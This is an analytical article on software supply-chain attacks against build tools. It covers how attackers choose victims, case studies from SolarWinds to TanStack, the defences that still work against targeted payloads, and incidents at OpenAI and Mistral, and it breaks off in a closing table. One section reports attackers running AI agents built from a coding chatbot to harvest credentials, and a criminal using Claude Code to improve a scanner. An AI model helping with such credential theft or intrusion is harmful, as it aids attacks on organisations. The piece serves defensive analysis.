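In October and November 2026, the wfx-loot campaign used stolen GitHub accounts to plant workflows that stole secrets. No one has publicly shown that the attacker selected particular victims. Only about 3% of the repositories the attacker probed are known to have run the malware.

In the Heroku case, a similar narrowing was evidence that the intruder chose its victims, because GitHub saw the intruder read organisations' names and then pick among them. Here the gap could have other causes. Some stolen accounts may have lacked permission to add a workflow, and some repositories may have had builds turned off or held no secrets. The attacker also deleted the records of the runs, so the true number may be higher.

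The breadth of the campaign suggests that the attacker took whatever the stolen accounts could reach. Any selection of victims would come later, when somebody decides which stolen secrets to use. Only the services those secrets open could provide evidence of that selection, and none has published a pattern like the one GitHub found in 2022.

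## When it pays an attacker to single out a victim

An attacker with secrets from thousands of organisations can't investigate them all by hand, and every break-in adds to the risk that somebody notices and closes the way in. A simple decision rule shows how these two limits can produce a short list of victims. It pays to pursue an organisation when

p × V > c + q × L

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds and V is what success would be worth. On the other side, c is the cost of the work, q is the chance that somebody notices, and L is the value of the access the attacker would then lose. The rule is only an illustration, since real attackers rarely know these numbers and probably few do the calculation.

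### Three victims with invented numbers

Suppose an attacker secretly controls a shared build tool and expects to steal another $200,000 worth of secrets through it if nobody finds out, so L is $200,000. The tool's users include a small firm, a cryptocurrency exchange and a software maker whose products run inside many other companies. The figures below are made up.

| | Small firm | Crypto exchange | Software maker |
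|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| Value of success (V) | $20,000 | $50 million | $3 million |
| **Expected gain (p × V)** | $4,000 | $1 million | $300,000 |
| Cost of the work (c) | $5,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Chance of being noticed (q) | 5% | 50% | 30% |
| Expected loss of access (q × L) | $10,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| **Expected cost (c + q × L)** | $15,000 | $200,000 | $110,000 |
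| Worth pursuing? | No | Yes | Yes |

The small firm is the easiest to break into, but it is the only one not worth attacking. The exchange is worth attacking even though an attack on it would fail 49 times out of 50. The software maker has much less to steal than the exchange, and most of its value to the attacker comes from its customers.

The answers depend heavily on L. If control of the tool were worth $2 million, none of the three would be worth pursuing, and the attacker would do better to wait or find a quieter method. If somebody had already discovered the tampering, L would be close to zero, making the exchange and the software maker even better targets. Attacking the small firm would still cost $1,000 more than it was likely to bring in.

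A falling L could explain why the attackers rushed late in the tj-actions and Codecov attacks, when they had lost their access or could expect to lose it soon.

### Attack one, sort through many, or sell

The rule favours a narrow attack when the attacker already knows of one user worth far more than the rest, and when control of the tool is valuable enough to protect. A payload that checks for its target, like the one written for Coinbase, helps by lowering q. But the attacker has to find out beforehand that the victim uses the tool, and that research adds to c.

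An attacker who doesn't know who uses the tool, or which builds hold a useful key, has more reason to take everything and sort it later. Taking everything raises the chance of discovery, so it suits someone who expects to lose access to the tool soon or who can hide the theft well.

Selling access makes sense when someone else could make more from it. Suppose the attacker can get into the exchange but can't launder what they steal, which cuts the chance of a successful theft from 2% to 0.2%. The expected gain falls to $100,000, and the attack is no longer profitable. A gang that can launder money still has a 2% chance, and because it has no stake in the build tool, it can ignore L and expect a profit of $900,000. The attacker needs at least $100,000 to cover the risk that the gang's attack exposes the tool, so any price between $100,000 and $900,000 leaves both better off. Selling a whole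 collection of secrets also saves the attacker the work of sorting it.

### SolarWinds: 18,000 downloads and fewer than 100 victims

Attacks linked to governments test whether the rule holds outside ordinary crime, because spies don't value a victim in dollars. The best-known went through SolarWinds, which makes Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders inserted malicious code, called SUNBURST, while the company's automated systems were building Orion, and left its source code repository alone. They practised inserting code in October 2019, after at least nine months inside the company. SolarWinds released the altered versions between March and June 2020.

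Up to 18,000 customers downloaded one of those versions. SolarWinds estimated that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them, and noted that news reports had mistaken the larger figure for the number of victims.

Only part of the drop from 18,000 to 100 reflects the attackers' choices. Some customers never installed what they had downloaded. Others installed it on servers without internet access, where SUNBURST couldn't contact the attackers. Among customers whose servers could reach the internet, only a very small proportion showed any activity with the attackers' control server. SolarWinds based this on a sample of DNS records, which show the internet names that computers look up before they connect. It didn't publish the size of each group, so we can't work out how much of the drop was due to the attackers' selection.

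SolarWinds gave the same estimate in a filing to the US securities regulator. It had an obvious interest in a low number, but it said the figure agreed with estimates from US government bodies and other researchers. According to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*, the filing said the attackers activated the malware on only a handful of customers' networks.

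In its account, SolarWinds doesn't explain how the intruders chose their victims. They may have used the company's own records, because they moved a file that may have come from its customer portal. SolarWinds couldn't determine what the file contained, but the portal's databases held customers' names, the internet addresses that had downloaded software and the hardware identifiers of registered Orion servers. If the file included this information, the intruders could have recognised many customers before SUNBURST contacted the intruders' servers.

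The rule fits this behaviour well. Every network the attackers entered gave another security team a chance to find SUNBURST, and one discovery would have ended the attackers' access everywhere. They kept that access secret until late 2020, roughly nine months after the first altered release.

### CCleaner: a target list on the attackers' server

The evidence of selection is more direct for CCleaner, a program for tidying up personal computers, because investigators obtained the attackers' own database. In 2017 intruders put malware on the build server of Piriform, the company that made CCleaner. Cisco Talos (2017), the security research group that reported the attack, pointed out that Piriform's release therefore carried the malware under a genuine signature. The antivirus company Avast bought Piriform that July, and the altered version went out in August.

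About 2.27 million users downloaded the infected version of CCleaner. The malware sent each computer's name and lists of its installed software and running programs to the attackers' server, and it could also download a second program. According to Dark Reading's *CCleaner Malware Targeted Tech Giants Cisco, Google, Microsoft* (2017), code on the server listed major organisations, and a machine that connected from one of their networks received the second program. iTnews' *Avast-spread CCleaner malware targeted tech companies* reports that the list contained 23 technology companies, including Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Samsung.

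Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* reports that, according to the recovered database, 1,646,536 computers had contacted the attackers' server and 40 had received the second program. The database covered the whole attack except for about 40 hours after the server crashed.

Investigators' first estimates were much less accurate. Their logs covered only about three days and showed 20 infected machines at eight organisations. SecurityWeek reported that Avast thought the true number could be in the hundreds, but the fuller records showed 40. A short sample can mislead badly when attackers change their targets from day to day, as these did.

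Avast found that the attackers worked from names chosen in advance but also looked at which companies' computers were connecting, and they seem to have adjusted the list accordingly. The two organisations with the most infected computers were missing from the final list, which suggests that the attackers removed them after the second program reached them. Other companies that interested the attackers but didn't receive the program included internet providers, hosting companies and domain registrars. Avast thought the attackers might have used some of these for further supply-chain attacks, which is also why the software maker in the example is valuable.

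The attackers probably stopped at 40 computers because a household's computer was worth very little to a spy, and each extra copy of the second program gave a security company another chance to find it. Saving effort can't explain the limit, since sending the program to another computer would have taken almost none. Labour would have mattered more afterwards, when somebody had to explore each company's network by hand. Even running the server took a lot of attention. Avast counted 83 visits by its operator, with few on Saturdays and almost none on Sundays, and concluded that this was probably somebody's day job.

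Avast doesn't know whether the attackers planned to pursue all 40 computers, a few of them or none. In *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018), it reported finding ShadowPad, a tool for controlling computers remotely, on four of Piriform's own machines. It believed the attackers intended ShadowPad for CCleaner's users too, but found no sign that any of them had received it.

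The link to a government is also weaker than for SolarWinds. Avast considered a Chinese group called Axiom the likely culprit, partly because of ShadowPad. But Avast had earlier warned that the clues pointing to China would be easy to fake, and the operator's working hours suggested a time zone farther west.

Both attacks fit the rule, but the rule is easy to fit because anyone can pick values for p, V, q and L after an attack that make a short list of victims look sensible. A hidden attacker that had a lot of access to lose and still broke into thousands of networks would count against the rule. TeamPCP isn't such an attacker, because its malicious releases tended to last only hours and it had little to protect.

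### Why the fractions can't be averaged

The fraction of exposed organisations that attackers then pursued varies greatly between cases, and for some cases nobody has published enough data to calculate it.

| Case | Pursued | Exposed | Fraction | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCleaner, 2017 | 40 computers sent the second program | 1,646,536 computers that contacted the attackers | 0.0024% | Avast |
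| SolarWinds, 2020 | Fewer than 100 customers | Up to 18,000 customers that downloaded the update | Roughly 0.5% | SolarWinds |
| Codecov, 2021 | "Hundreds" of networks | More than 29,000 customers in total | Roughly 1% to 3% | Reuters' unnamed sources; Codecov's website |
| Heroku and Travis CI, 2022 | Dozens of organisations | Unknown | Unknown | GitHub |
| CircleCI, 2022 | Fewer than 5 customers that reported break-ins | Unknown | Unknown | CircleCI |
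| tj-actions, 2025 | 1 known repository, at Coinbase | More than 23,000 repositories that used the action | About 0.004% | Gil and colleagues |
| Trivy and LiteLLM, 2026 | At least 1 ransomware victim | More than 2,500 organisations possibly exposed | About 0.04%, probably too low | Sophos; CloudSEK |

The rows count different things, so one chosen company could count as 1 in one row and 20 in another. The "exposed" column mixes customers who only used a tool with computers that definitely ran malicious code. "Pursued" covers everything from receiving a second program to suffering a ransomware attack.

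The result also depends on the averaging method. The simple average of the CCleaner and SolarWinds fractions is about 0.3%. Dividing total victims by the total exposed gives about 0.008%, more than 30 times smaller, because CCleaner's million and a half computers far outnumber SolarWinds' customers.

The public cases are also a biased sample, because the table can only include attacks that somebody noticed. An attacker who quietly entered one company and left may never have been noticed, so the missing cases are likely to be the most narrowly targeted.

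Even an accurate average would be a poor guide to any particular company's risk. In the worked example, the attacker pursues the exchange and the software maker and ignores the small firm. If 997 more small firms used the same tool, the attacker would pursue 0.2% of the companies. That figure would badly understate the risk to the exchange and the software maker, and overstate the risk to the small firms.

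### When software does the sorting

Attackers single out victims largely because skilled work is expensive, and AI agents are making it cheaper. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) describes a break-in that Unit 42 estimated would normally take people about two weeks. The methods were mostly familiar, and the main change was speed.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published by the company's threat intelligence group on September 8, describes a more widely reported case. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker broke into one organisation's cloud systems, then built a group of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents scanned other systems and collected credentials, fixing their own errors and changing internet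 addresses without an operator. The agents took thousands of credentials in under six hours, which CyberInsider says included building and launching the system.

This is good evidence that agents can steal credentials quickly. It is weaker evidence about how attackers choose victims, because neither account describes what the attacker did with the credentials, and the theft didn't go through a build tool. CyberInsider reports a separate discovery by Google that is more directly relevant to sorting. Google found an exposed server running an AI-based system called Recon, whose dashboard could organise and validate more than 23,800 stolen secrets.

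The fullest account of this kind of sorting comes from another server that a criminal left open. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operation, apparently run by one person, that scanned millions of websites for a flaw and broke into more than 900 companies. After each break-in, the scanner sent the operator a one-line message summarising who the victim was, what level of access it had gained and which secrets it could reach. The operator could sort through hundreds of break-ins by reading these messages, but still concentrated deeper work on organisations above a certain value, especially in finance, cryptocurrency and retail.

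The operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to understand, repair and improve the scanner, which made a large operation manageable for one person. The published records don't show Claude Code deciding which companies to pursue, and the operator apparently still made those choices.

In the worked example, cutting the cost of attacking a small firm can make it profitable to attack many at once, even though attacking just one still isn't worthwhile. Suppose agents cut that cost from $5,000 to $100. To attack one small firm, the attacker would risk $10,000 worth of access for an expected gain of $4,000. Attacking 100 at the same time would raise the expected gain to $400,000. Somebody would almost certainly notice, but the attacker can lose the build tool only once, at a cost of about $199,000. The work would cost another $10,000, compared with $500,000 at the old price.

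Cheap labour could therefore push attackers towards either a few very valuable victims or everyone at once. This calculation assumes that the agents finish before defenders respond, so speed matters as much as price. In The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, warned that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". Fast agents might also be able to use job tokens that a human thief usually can't.

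After sorting victims, an attacker still has to turn access into money, and agents may not reduce the cost of extortion or money laundering as much as they reduce the cost of sorting. But they can help with the break-in. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes a supply-chain attack in which the thieves used language models to automate the search for credentials. The thieves went from a developer's computer to full control of a company's cloud in less than 72 hours by abusing the trust between its build service and its cloud provider.

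By November 2026, Google was describing AI systems that watch for software updates, work out which flaw each one fixes and build an attack on it without human involvement (Mancini, 2026). Attackers with such systems can reach more organisations before those organisations install the fix, which raises p for the small firm as well as the exchange.

Criminals who expect to lose their access within hours have the most to gain from attacking everyone. The Bissa operator's behaviour suggests that many will still save their deeper work for the richest victims, at least while that work needs a person. Spies who want to stay hidden have much less reason to start attacking everyone. If the build tool in the example were worth $2 million to them, attacking all 100 small firms would be a bad trade, however cheap the agents were. They could use the same agents to search a stolen collection for the few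 organisations they wanted, and leave the rest alone.

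## Which defences still work when only one victim is attacked

Companies often learn about a compromised build tool from someone outside the company. A customer who compared two checksums exposed the Codecov breach, and a researcher warned Coinbase that its builds were running malicious code. When malware steals from every build, thousands of people have a chance to notice. But if the malware first checks whose build it is in and acts only in the victim's, everyone else sees nothing unusual when their builds run and would have to find it by reading or scanning the code.

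Defences that rely on outside warnings, or on the attacker needing time, are weaker when the attacker targets only one company. Most other defences work inside a company's own builds and are about equally effective against targeted and untargeted payloads.

| Defence | Mass payload | Targeted payload |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Stops a moved tag | Equally good |
| Cool-down period | Usually outlasts the attack | Helps only if somebody finds the code without seeing it act |
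| Checksum comparison | Catches a file swapped after release | Equally good |
| Build provenance (a signed record of where a package was built) | Can expose a release made outside the project's own build | Equally good |
| Workflow scanner | Finds some weaknesses before an attack | Equally good |
| Limits on permissions and outgoing traffic | Reduce what malicious code can do or send | Equally good |
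| Short-lived credentials | Often expire before the thief can sort them | Weaker, because the attacker is ready to use them |
| Decoy credentials (fake keys that raise an alarm when used) | Good if the thief tries every key | Weaker if the thief knows which key to take |

### Waiting for somebody else to look

A company with a cool-down period doesn't install a new package version until it has been public for a set time. This works well against mass attacks because they tend to be short. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious package versions on npm or PyPI. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40, with the removal time of the remaining release unknown. But the sample contains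 only attacks that somebody noticed.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, had set a cool-down by the end of April 2026. The most common choice was seven days. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, Dependabot now waits three days by default, except for security fixes.

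A targeted payload can get past a cool-down, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10,000 companies install a malicious version on the day it comes out, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of noticing if the code misbehaves in its builds. If the code steals from all of them, the chance that at least one notices is about 63% on the first day and 99.9% within a week. Now suppose the code steals only from one other company, which waits seven days before installing new versions. There is no theft for anyone to notice during that week, because the code can't act until the company installs it.

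The company still gains something by waiting, because researchers and automated scanners can inspect the code in the meantime. A line that checks for one company's name ought to look suspicious to any reader. But Datadog Security Labs points out that scanners detect only what they have rules for, and that malicious code takes longer to discover if it doesn't run on installation. SolarWinds' altered updates went undetected for about nine months, far longer than any practical cool-down. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors or compromised build systems.

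The package manager pnpm now waits one day by default before installing a new version, but according to Santos-Grueiro it will install one sooner if no older version fits. A cool-down also can't stop a moved tag, because there is no update to hold back.

### Pinned code and matching checksums

Pinning a dependency to a hash protects against a moved tag, whoever the attacker is targeting. If the attacker reached Coinbase's agentkit by moving a tag, a pinned hash would have kept the malicious code out. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why "Trusted Publishing" Can't Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) reports that OpenAI had neither a pinned hash nor a cool-down (a delay before using new releases) when its signing workflow ran a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript library.

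Pinning protects a company only if the version it chose was clean. A company that pins a malicious commit keeps running it even after the maintainers repair the tag.

An attacker targeting one company can also look for actions it forgot to pin. Many projects keep release branches, which are separate copies of the code for maintaining older versions. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, checked 474,490 of these branches in projects that had fixed a workflow weakness on their main branch. The weakness remained on 47.3% of them. When the main branch's fix was for an unpinned action and the release branch contained the same workflow, 91.6% of branches were still exposed. Some of these branches are probably abandoned, but in a sample of 600, just over half of the vulnerable ones had been changed in the past two years.

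Comparing checksums also needs no outside warning, as long as the attacker can't alter the published checksum. It can work especially well when the attacker alters the file for a single customer, since that file won't match the one everybody else received. A target-checking payload creates no such mismatch because every customer gets the same file. If the attacker adds the code during the build, as at SolarWinds, the maker's own checksum will match the malicious version.

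### What TanStack's signatures attested

Build provenance is meant to show that a package came from its project's usual build. The build service gives the job a short-lived identity token, and the signing service Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity. The certificate names the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag. On npm and PyPI, a project can also register a workflow as its "trusted publisher", which can release packages without a maintainer's password.

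A thief who publishes from their own computer may leave the new version without the provenance that earlier versions had. A customer can check for this on the first day, without anyone else's help. pnpm has an optional rule that refuses any version with weaker evidence than an earlier one. When Santos-Grueiro replayed it on the 41 malicious releases, it flagged 17, including all five that a one-day cool-down would have let through. It missed the others because their packages had never had provenance, or had adopted it only after the attack. Santos-Grueiro also estimates that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding their own evidence.

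One drawback is that the rule blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because a maintainer had published a single security fix by hand.

In May 2026 an attacker got malicious code into a genuine release job at TanStack, which publishes widely used JavaScript libraries. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* traces the attack to a change that an outsider proposed to TanStack Router. A workflow with the pull_request_target trigger ran the outsider's code, which altered the project's cache, a store of files that jobs reuse to save time. When the release job later loaded the cache, the malicious code ran with permission to write to the repository and request an identity token.

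The attacker took the identity token from the runner's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the attacker never modified the publishing workflow.

All 84 versions had valid provenance. As Patch Day Alert explains, the signed record correctly showed that the build had run in TanStack's repository, through its own workflow and on its main branch. But it did not show that the maintainers had reviewed everything the job ran, that the cache was clean, or that anyone at TanStack had meant to publish these versions.

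CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls the TanStack attack the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance. By late September 2026, Santos-Grueiro had counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers. TanStack probably accounts for most of these versions, and pnpm's rule flagged none of the 119.

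Adventures in Nodeland makes the related argument that provenance can't show whether a maintainer was in control of their own computer. That is right, but its main example, Axios, is a poor one because, in Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, the two malicious versions lacked the evidence that earlier versions had, and pnpm's rule would have flagged both.

The TanStack malware stole from anyone who installed it, and an outside researcher spotted it within 20 minutes, according to the project's own account, as copied in traeai's *Postmortem*. If the malware had acted at only one company, its provenance would still have been valid, but far fewer people would have had a reason to examine it.

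### How well scanners find weak workflows

Workflow scanners check a project's workflow files for weaknesses, including the trigger that attackers used against both TanStack and SpotBugs. Because they check for ways in, they work equally well no matter how few victims the payload targets.

Fares and colleagues ran nine open-source scanners on 2,722 workflows from large technology companies. To measure the scanners' accuracy, they examined 54 of the workflows by hand and found 448 weaknesses, 330 of which were unpinned dependencies. In the table, precision is the share of a scanner's reports that were correct, and recall is the share of the real weaknesses it found.

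| Scanner | What the score covers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| zizmor | Seven kinds of weakness | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| poutine | The same seven kinds | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| frizbee | Unpinned dependencies | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| scharf | Unpinned dependencies | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| scorecard | Unpinned dependencies | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| zizmor | Unpinned dependencies | 1.00 | 0.14 |

The scanners that specialise in pinning did well. The results for dangerous triggers are much less informative, because the sample contained only three. The semgrep scanner found one of them.

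Ma and colleagues got very different results for zizmor than Fares and colleagues did, with 96.8% precision and 99.1% recall on 200 workflow files. They tested a different version and apparently judged its reports by zizmor's own rules, whereas Fares and colleagues used their own list of weaknesses. Neither study's score is a reliable estimate of how many of a company's mistakes zizmor would catch.

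Seven of the nine scanners typically took less than half a second per workflow, so a project can run several without much delay. But a scanner examines only the files it is given, so Coinbase could not have used one to find the reviewdog token in SpotBugs' settings.

### One token for every step

Once malicious code is running, the damage depends partly on the job's permissions. A project can restrict what a job's token may do on GitHub, and once it lists any permission, those it leaves out are set to no access. Agentkit's workflow had every write permission, so even this basic limit might have made the stolen token much less useful.

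GitHub applies a token's permissions to the whole job. If one step needs to comment on pull requests, an action that only lists changed files can comment on them too. Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2026) built *Granite*, a system that sets permissions for each step. Granite gives each step a stand-in token and routes its requests through a separate controller, which checks them against that step's permissions. If a request is allowed, the controller swaps in the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. A malicious step that bypasses the controller has only the stand-in token, which GitHub won't accept.

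Moazen and colleagues used a database of the permissions that common actions need to estimate that 46.3% of 12,915 jobs gave at least one step more access than it needed. They then ran 39 of the jobs identified this way and confirmed the problem in 38. When they ignored permission to read data that was already public, only 14 remained, so the 46.3% figure probably overstates the danger.

The researchers also modified actions in ten jobs to misuse their permissions. All ten attacks worked on GitHub's ordinary runner software, but Granite blocked them all and slowed steps by 7.9% on average. However, the researchers designed the attacks themselves, and Granite works only on machines that a company runs itself. Developers also have to approve each step's permissions, ideally after observing trusted versions of the actions.

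Granite would probably have prevented the attacker from stealing agentkit's job token. But it isn't designed to protect personal access tokens, three of which the attacker had stolen before reaching Coinbase, or identity tokens like the one taken at TanStack.

A company can also restrict which internet addresses its builds can contact. That could have stopped Codecov's altered script from sending secrets to the intruders' server, no matter which customers they were targeting. The malicious reviewdog action didn't need to contact an attacker's server, because it printed secrets in the build log. In a 2026 attack that Moazen and colleagues describe, malicious packages saved stolen secrets in the victims' own repositories on GitHub, which most builds need to reach.

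### Keys that expire and keys that raise an alarm

Short-lived credentials hinder only thieves who need time. TanStack's attacker used the identity token straight away, before it could expire.

Decoy credentials don't depend on speed. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, had placed thousands of them in its code and systems. One raised an alarm on April 26, 2025, so the company didn't need another company to report the attack first. An intruder had exploited a new workflow to steal a limited number of tokens. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) explains that the decoys revealed the intruder's trail. The company found no changed code and no access to customer data.

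Decoy keys work only if the thief tries one. A thief who tests many stolen keys automatically probably will, but one who came for a single publishing key may never try the others.

### When nobody else reports a break-in

A year later, Grafana Labs learned of another intrusion from a ransom demand. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) records that the TanStack malware ran on the company's machines at 19:21 UTC on May 11, about a minute after the attacker began publishing. The company replaced the credentials it believed had leaked, but missed one. VPNCentral's *Grafana GitHub Breach Tied to TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that the company had wrongly judged one workflow to be unaffected.

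The first recorded misuse of that credential came 60 hours after the leak. Later that day, May 14, the intruder began copying all of the company's repositories. The security team learned of the ransom demand on the morning of May 16, about 43 hours after the copying began. Grafana Labs refused to pay, and neither its own investigation nor an outside one found that the intruder had tampered with software delivered to users.

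A month without break-in reports from other users of the tool should reassure an exposed company only if the attackers were using everybody's secrets, because somebody would probably have noticed by then. If the attackers wanted only one victim, the lack of reports doesn't show that the company is safe.

Suppose the attackers chose exactly one of the exposed companies, and that any victim has a 50% chance of noticing and reporting the intrusion within a month. A cryptocurrency exchange thinks there is a 30% chance that it was the victim. If a month passes without a report from anyone else, that chance should rise to about 46%, because silence is less likely if the victim was another company. If the exchange then finds nothing when it searches its own systems with a method that detects 90% of intrusions, the chance falls to about 8%.

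The company therefore has to investigate for itself and replace every secret its jobs could have read, including those in workflows that look unaffected. It should also search its logs from well before the published start of the attack. In the tj-actions attack, Agentkit leaked its token almost two hours before the attacker released the malicious version to everyone else.

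## What build-tool attacks have done to OpenAI and Mistral

Between March and May 2026, compromised developer tools reached two companies that train advanced AI models, OpenAI and the French company Mistral, as well as Mercor, a contractor that supplies training data to several such companies. The thieves took credentials and probably some source code. None of the three companies has reported the theft of model weights, the trained numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model. The public evidence suggests that the attackers who broke into the tools weren't targeting any of these companies in particular.

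### The signing job that ran a malicious Axios

Programs use the Axios library to request data over the web, and developers download it more than 100 million times a week. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*, attackers took over a lead maintainer's npm account in late March and published two malicious versions. These versions installed a tool for controlling the victim's computer remotely and stayed online for only a few hours.

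OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that one of the company's GitHub workflows downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios during those hours on March 31. The workflow signed OpenAI's Mac apps, including ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, so it had access to the certificate that identifies those apps as OpenAI's.

OpenAI traced the incident to a misconfigured workflow that used a movable tag instead of a commit hash and set no minimum age for new packages. A one-day minimum would have kept out the malicious Axios version, which was online for only a few hours, but it is less clear how the tag contributed. The attackers published through Axios's npm account, and OpenAI did not report that anyone had tampered with a GitHub action. Pinning an action to a commit hash would have helped only if the action also fixed the version of Axios it installed.

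OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably not taken the certificate. It based this on when the code ran, when the certificate entered the job, the order of the job's steps, and "other mitigating factors". A job can load its certificate just before signing, and code that finishes before then can't take it. But the steps of a job share a machine, so a remote-control tool that kept running could have taken the certificate once it was loaded. OpenAI didn't publish the timings or specify the other factors, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

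OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway, because a thief who had it could have signed malware that looked like ChatGPT. Mac users had to update their apps by May 8, when the company planned to revoke the old certificate. It could wait four weeks because Apple normally has to check, or notarize, Mac software before a computer will open it. OpenAI arranged to block new notarizations that used the old certificate, so a newly forged app would have opened only if the user overrode the Mac's protections.

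Notarization also gave OpenAI better evidence than HashiCorp had in 2021, when a thief could have signed a forgery without leaving a record. Someone with OpenAI's certificate would have had to submit a forgery to Apple to get it past a Mac's default settings. OpenAI reviewed every notarization made with the exposed material and found no unexpected ones.

### North Korea and a very common library

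Security researchers attribute the Axios attack to the North Korean group UNC1069. SecurityWeek notes that the access could be useful for espionage, but that the group is mainly known for stealing cryptocurrency and making money in other ways.

Hackers linked to a state therefore ran code inside a build at OpenAI, but their method would have been a strange choice for a deliberate attack on the company. An attacker who wanted only OpenAI had good reason to keep the code inactive everywhere else, as the tj-actions attacker did to reach Coinbase. The malicious version of Axios ran much more widely. The security company Huntress found evidence of compromise on 135 machines, and Wiz saw the malicious version run in 3% of the environments it classed as affected. Each firm sees only part of the internet, so these figures aren't totals.

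With a remote-control tool, the attackers could have looked through the machines that contacted them and picked out the interesting ones later. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed its users' data or compromised its systems or intellectual property. If the job ran on one of GitHub's hosted runners, the machine disappeared when the job ended. OpenAI was almost certainly caught up in the attack along with everyone else who installed the package. Nobody has said publicly whether the attackers noticed they had reached it.

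### Two employees' devices

An attacker published the malicious TanStack packages on May 11, three days after the date OpenAI had set for revoking the certificate. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and then searched for credentials in some of the internal code repositories those employees could open.

OpenAI confirmed that the attacker had taken "only limited credential material" from the repositories, and no other information or code. It isolated the affected systems, replaced all the credentials in those repositories and temporarily restricted the workflows that deploy its code.

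The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, Mac and Windows products, and the Q&A in the same statement adds Android. OpenAI called them "impacted" and replaced them as a precaution, but did not make clear whether they were among the credentials the attacker took. Mac users had to update again by June 12, five weeks after the previous deadline.

OpenAI found no malicious software signed with any of its certificates. This is good evidence that nobody misused the Mac certificates, because OpenAI could again check the notarizations. The evidence is weaker for Windows, where a thief with the key could have signed a file privately.

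After the Axios attack, OpenAI had sped up work on several defences. It better protected the credentials its builds used, began setting a minimum age for new packages and added software to check their provenance. But it was introducing these in phases, and 41 days after its signing workflow ran the malicious version of Axios, the two devices still did not have the settings that, according to OpenAI, would have prevented the download. Of the new controls, the minimum age is the most likely to have worked, because the TanStack packages had valid provenance.

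Better protection for build jobs could not have solved the whole problem, since signing certificates also sat in repositories that employees' devices could reach.

OpenAI was probably an incidental victim this time too. The activity it saw matched researchers' earlier descriptions of the malware, which looked for credentials wherever it ran. OpenAI did not mention any search for research or models, and it found no misuse of the stolen credentials.

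However, OpenAI published its statement only two days after the attack, a day before the first recorded misuse of the credential that Grafana Labs had failed to replace. OpenAI had replaced its exposed credentials by then, which should have prevented attackers from returning in a similar way.

OpenAI says attackers are increasingly targeting shared dependencies and development tools "rather than any single company". This fits both of its incidents. It is also a convenient view for OpenAI, which could have stopped both incidents with a setting it controlled, though it was open about those settings. The distinction does not always hold, since the attacker who targeted Coinbase compromised shared tools to reach that one company.

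### Mistral's code goes on sale

A worm called Mini Shai-Hulud carried the TanStack attack to Mistral and used the company to spread further. According to Mistral's May 12 advisory (Mistral, 2026), the attack led to tampered versions of its software development kits, the libraries developers use to connect their programs to Mistral's models. Nine versions were available on npm and one on PyPI, each set for roughly three hours.

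The npm versions did no harm because they called a file that didn't exist. The PyPI version worked on Linux, which most servers run, and began collecting credentials when a program loaded the library. A lab can therefore be both a victim and a supplier in this kind of attack, since anyone who installed the bad library was also exposed.

Mistral's investigation found that one developer's device was involved, with "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure". It closed the investigation on May 14.

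TeamPCP, the group behind the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, also offered for sale what it described as Mistral's internal code. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reports that the listing advertised about 450 repositories, or 5 gigabytes, for $25,000. The seller promised to sell to only one buyer and threatened to publish everything within a week if nobody paid. Repository names such as "mistral-inference-internal" and "pfizer-rfp-2025" resembled those of real company projects, but the listing included no samples.

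Mistral confirmed more in a later statement to the press than it had in its advisory. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the company acknowledged that a codebase management system had been compromised, but said the affected data was not part of its core code repositories.

Both statements could be accurate if Mistral doesn't count that system as part of its infrastructure, perhaps because another company hosts it. But customers who read only the advisory would not have learned that intruders had got into a system that manages Mistral's code.

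| Question | Mistral's position | TeamPCP's claim | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did attackers alter its public libraries? | Yes, ten versions | Not at issue | Confirmed |
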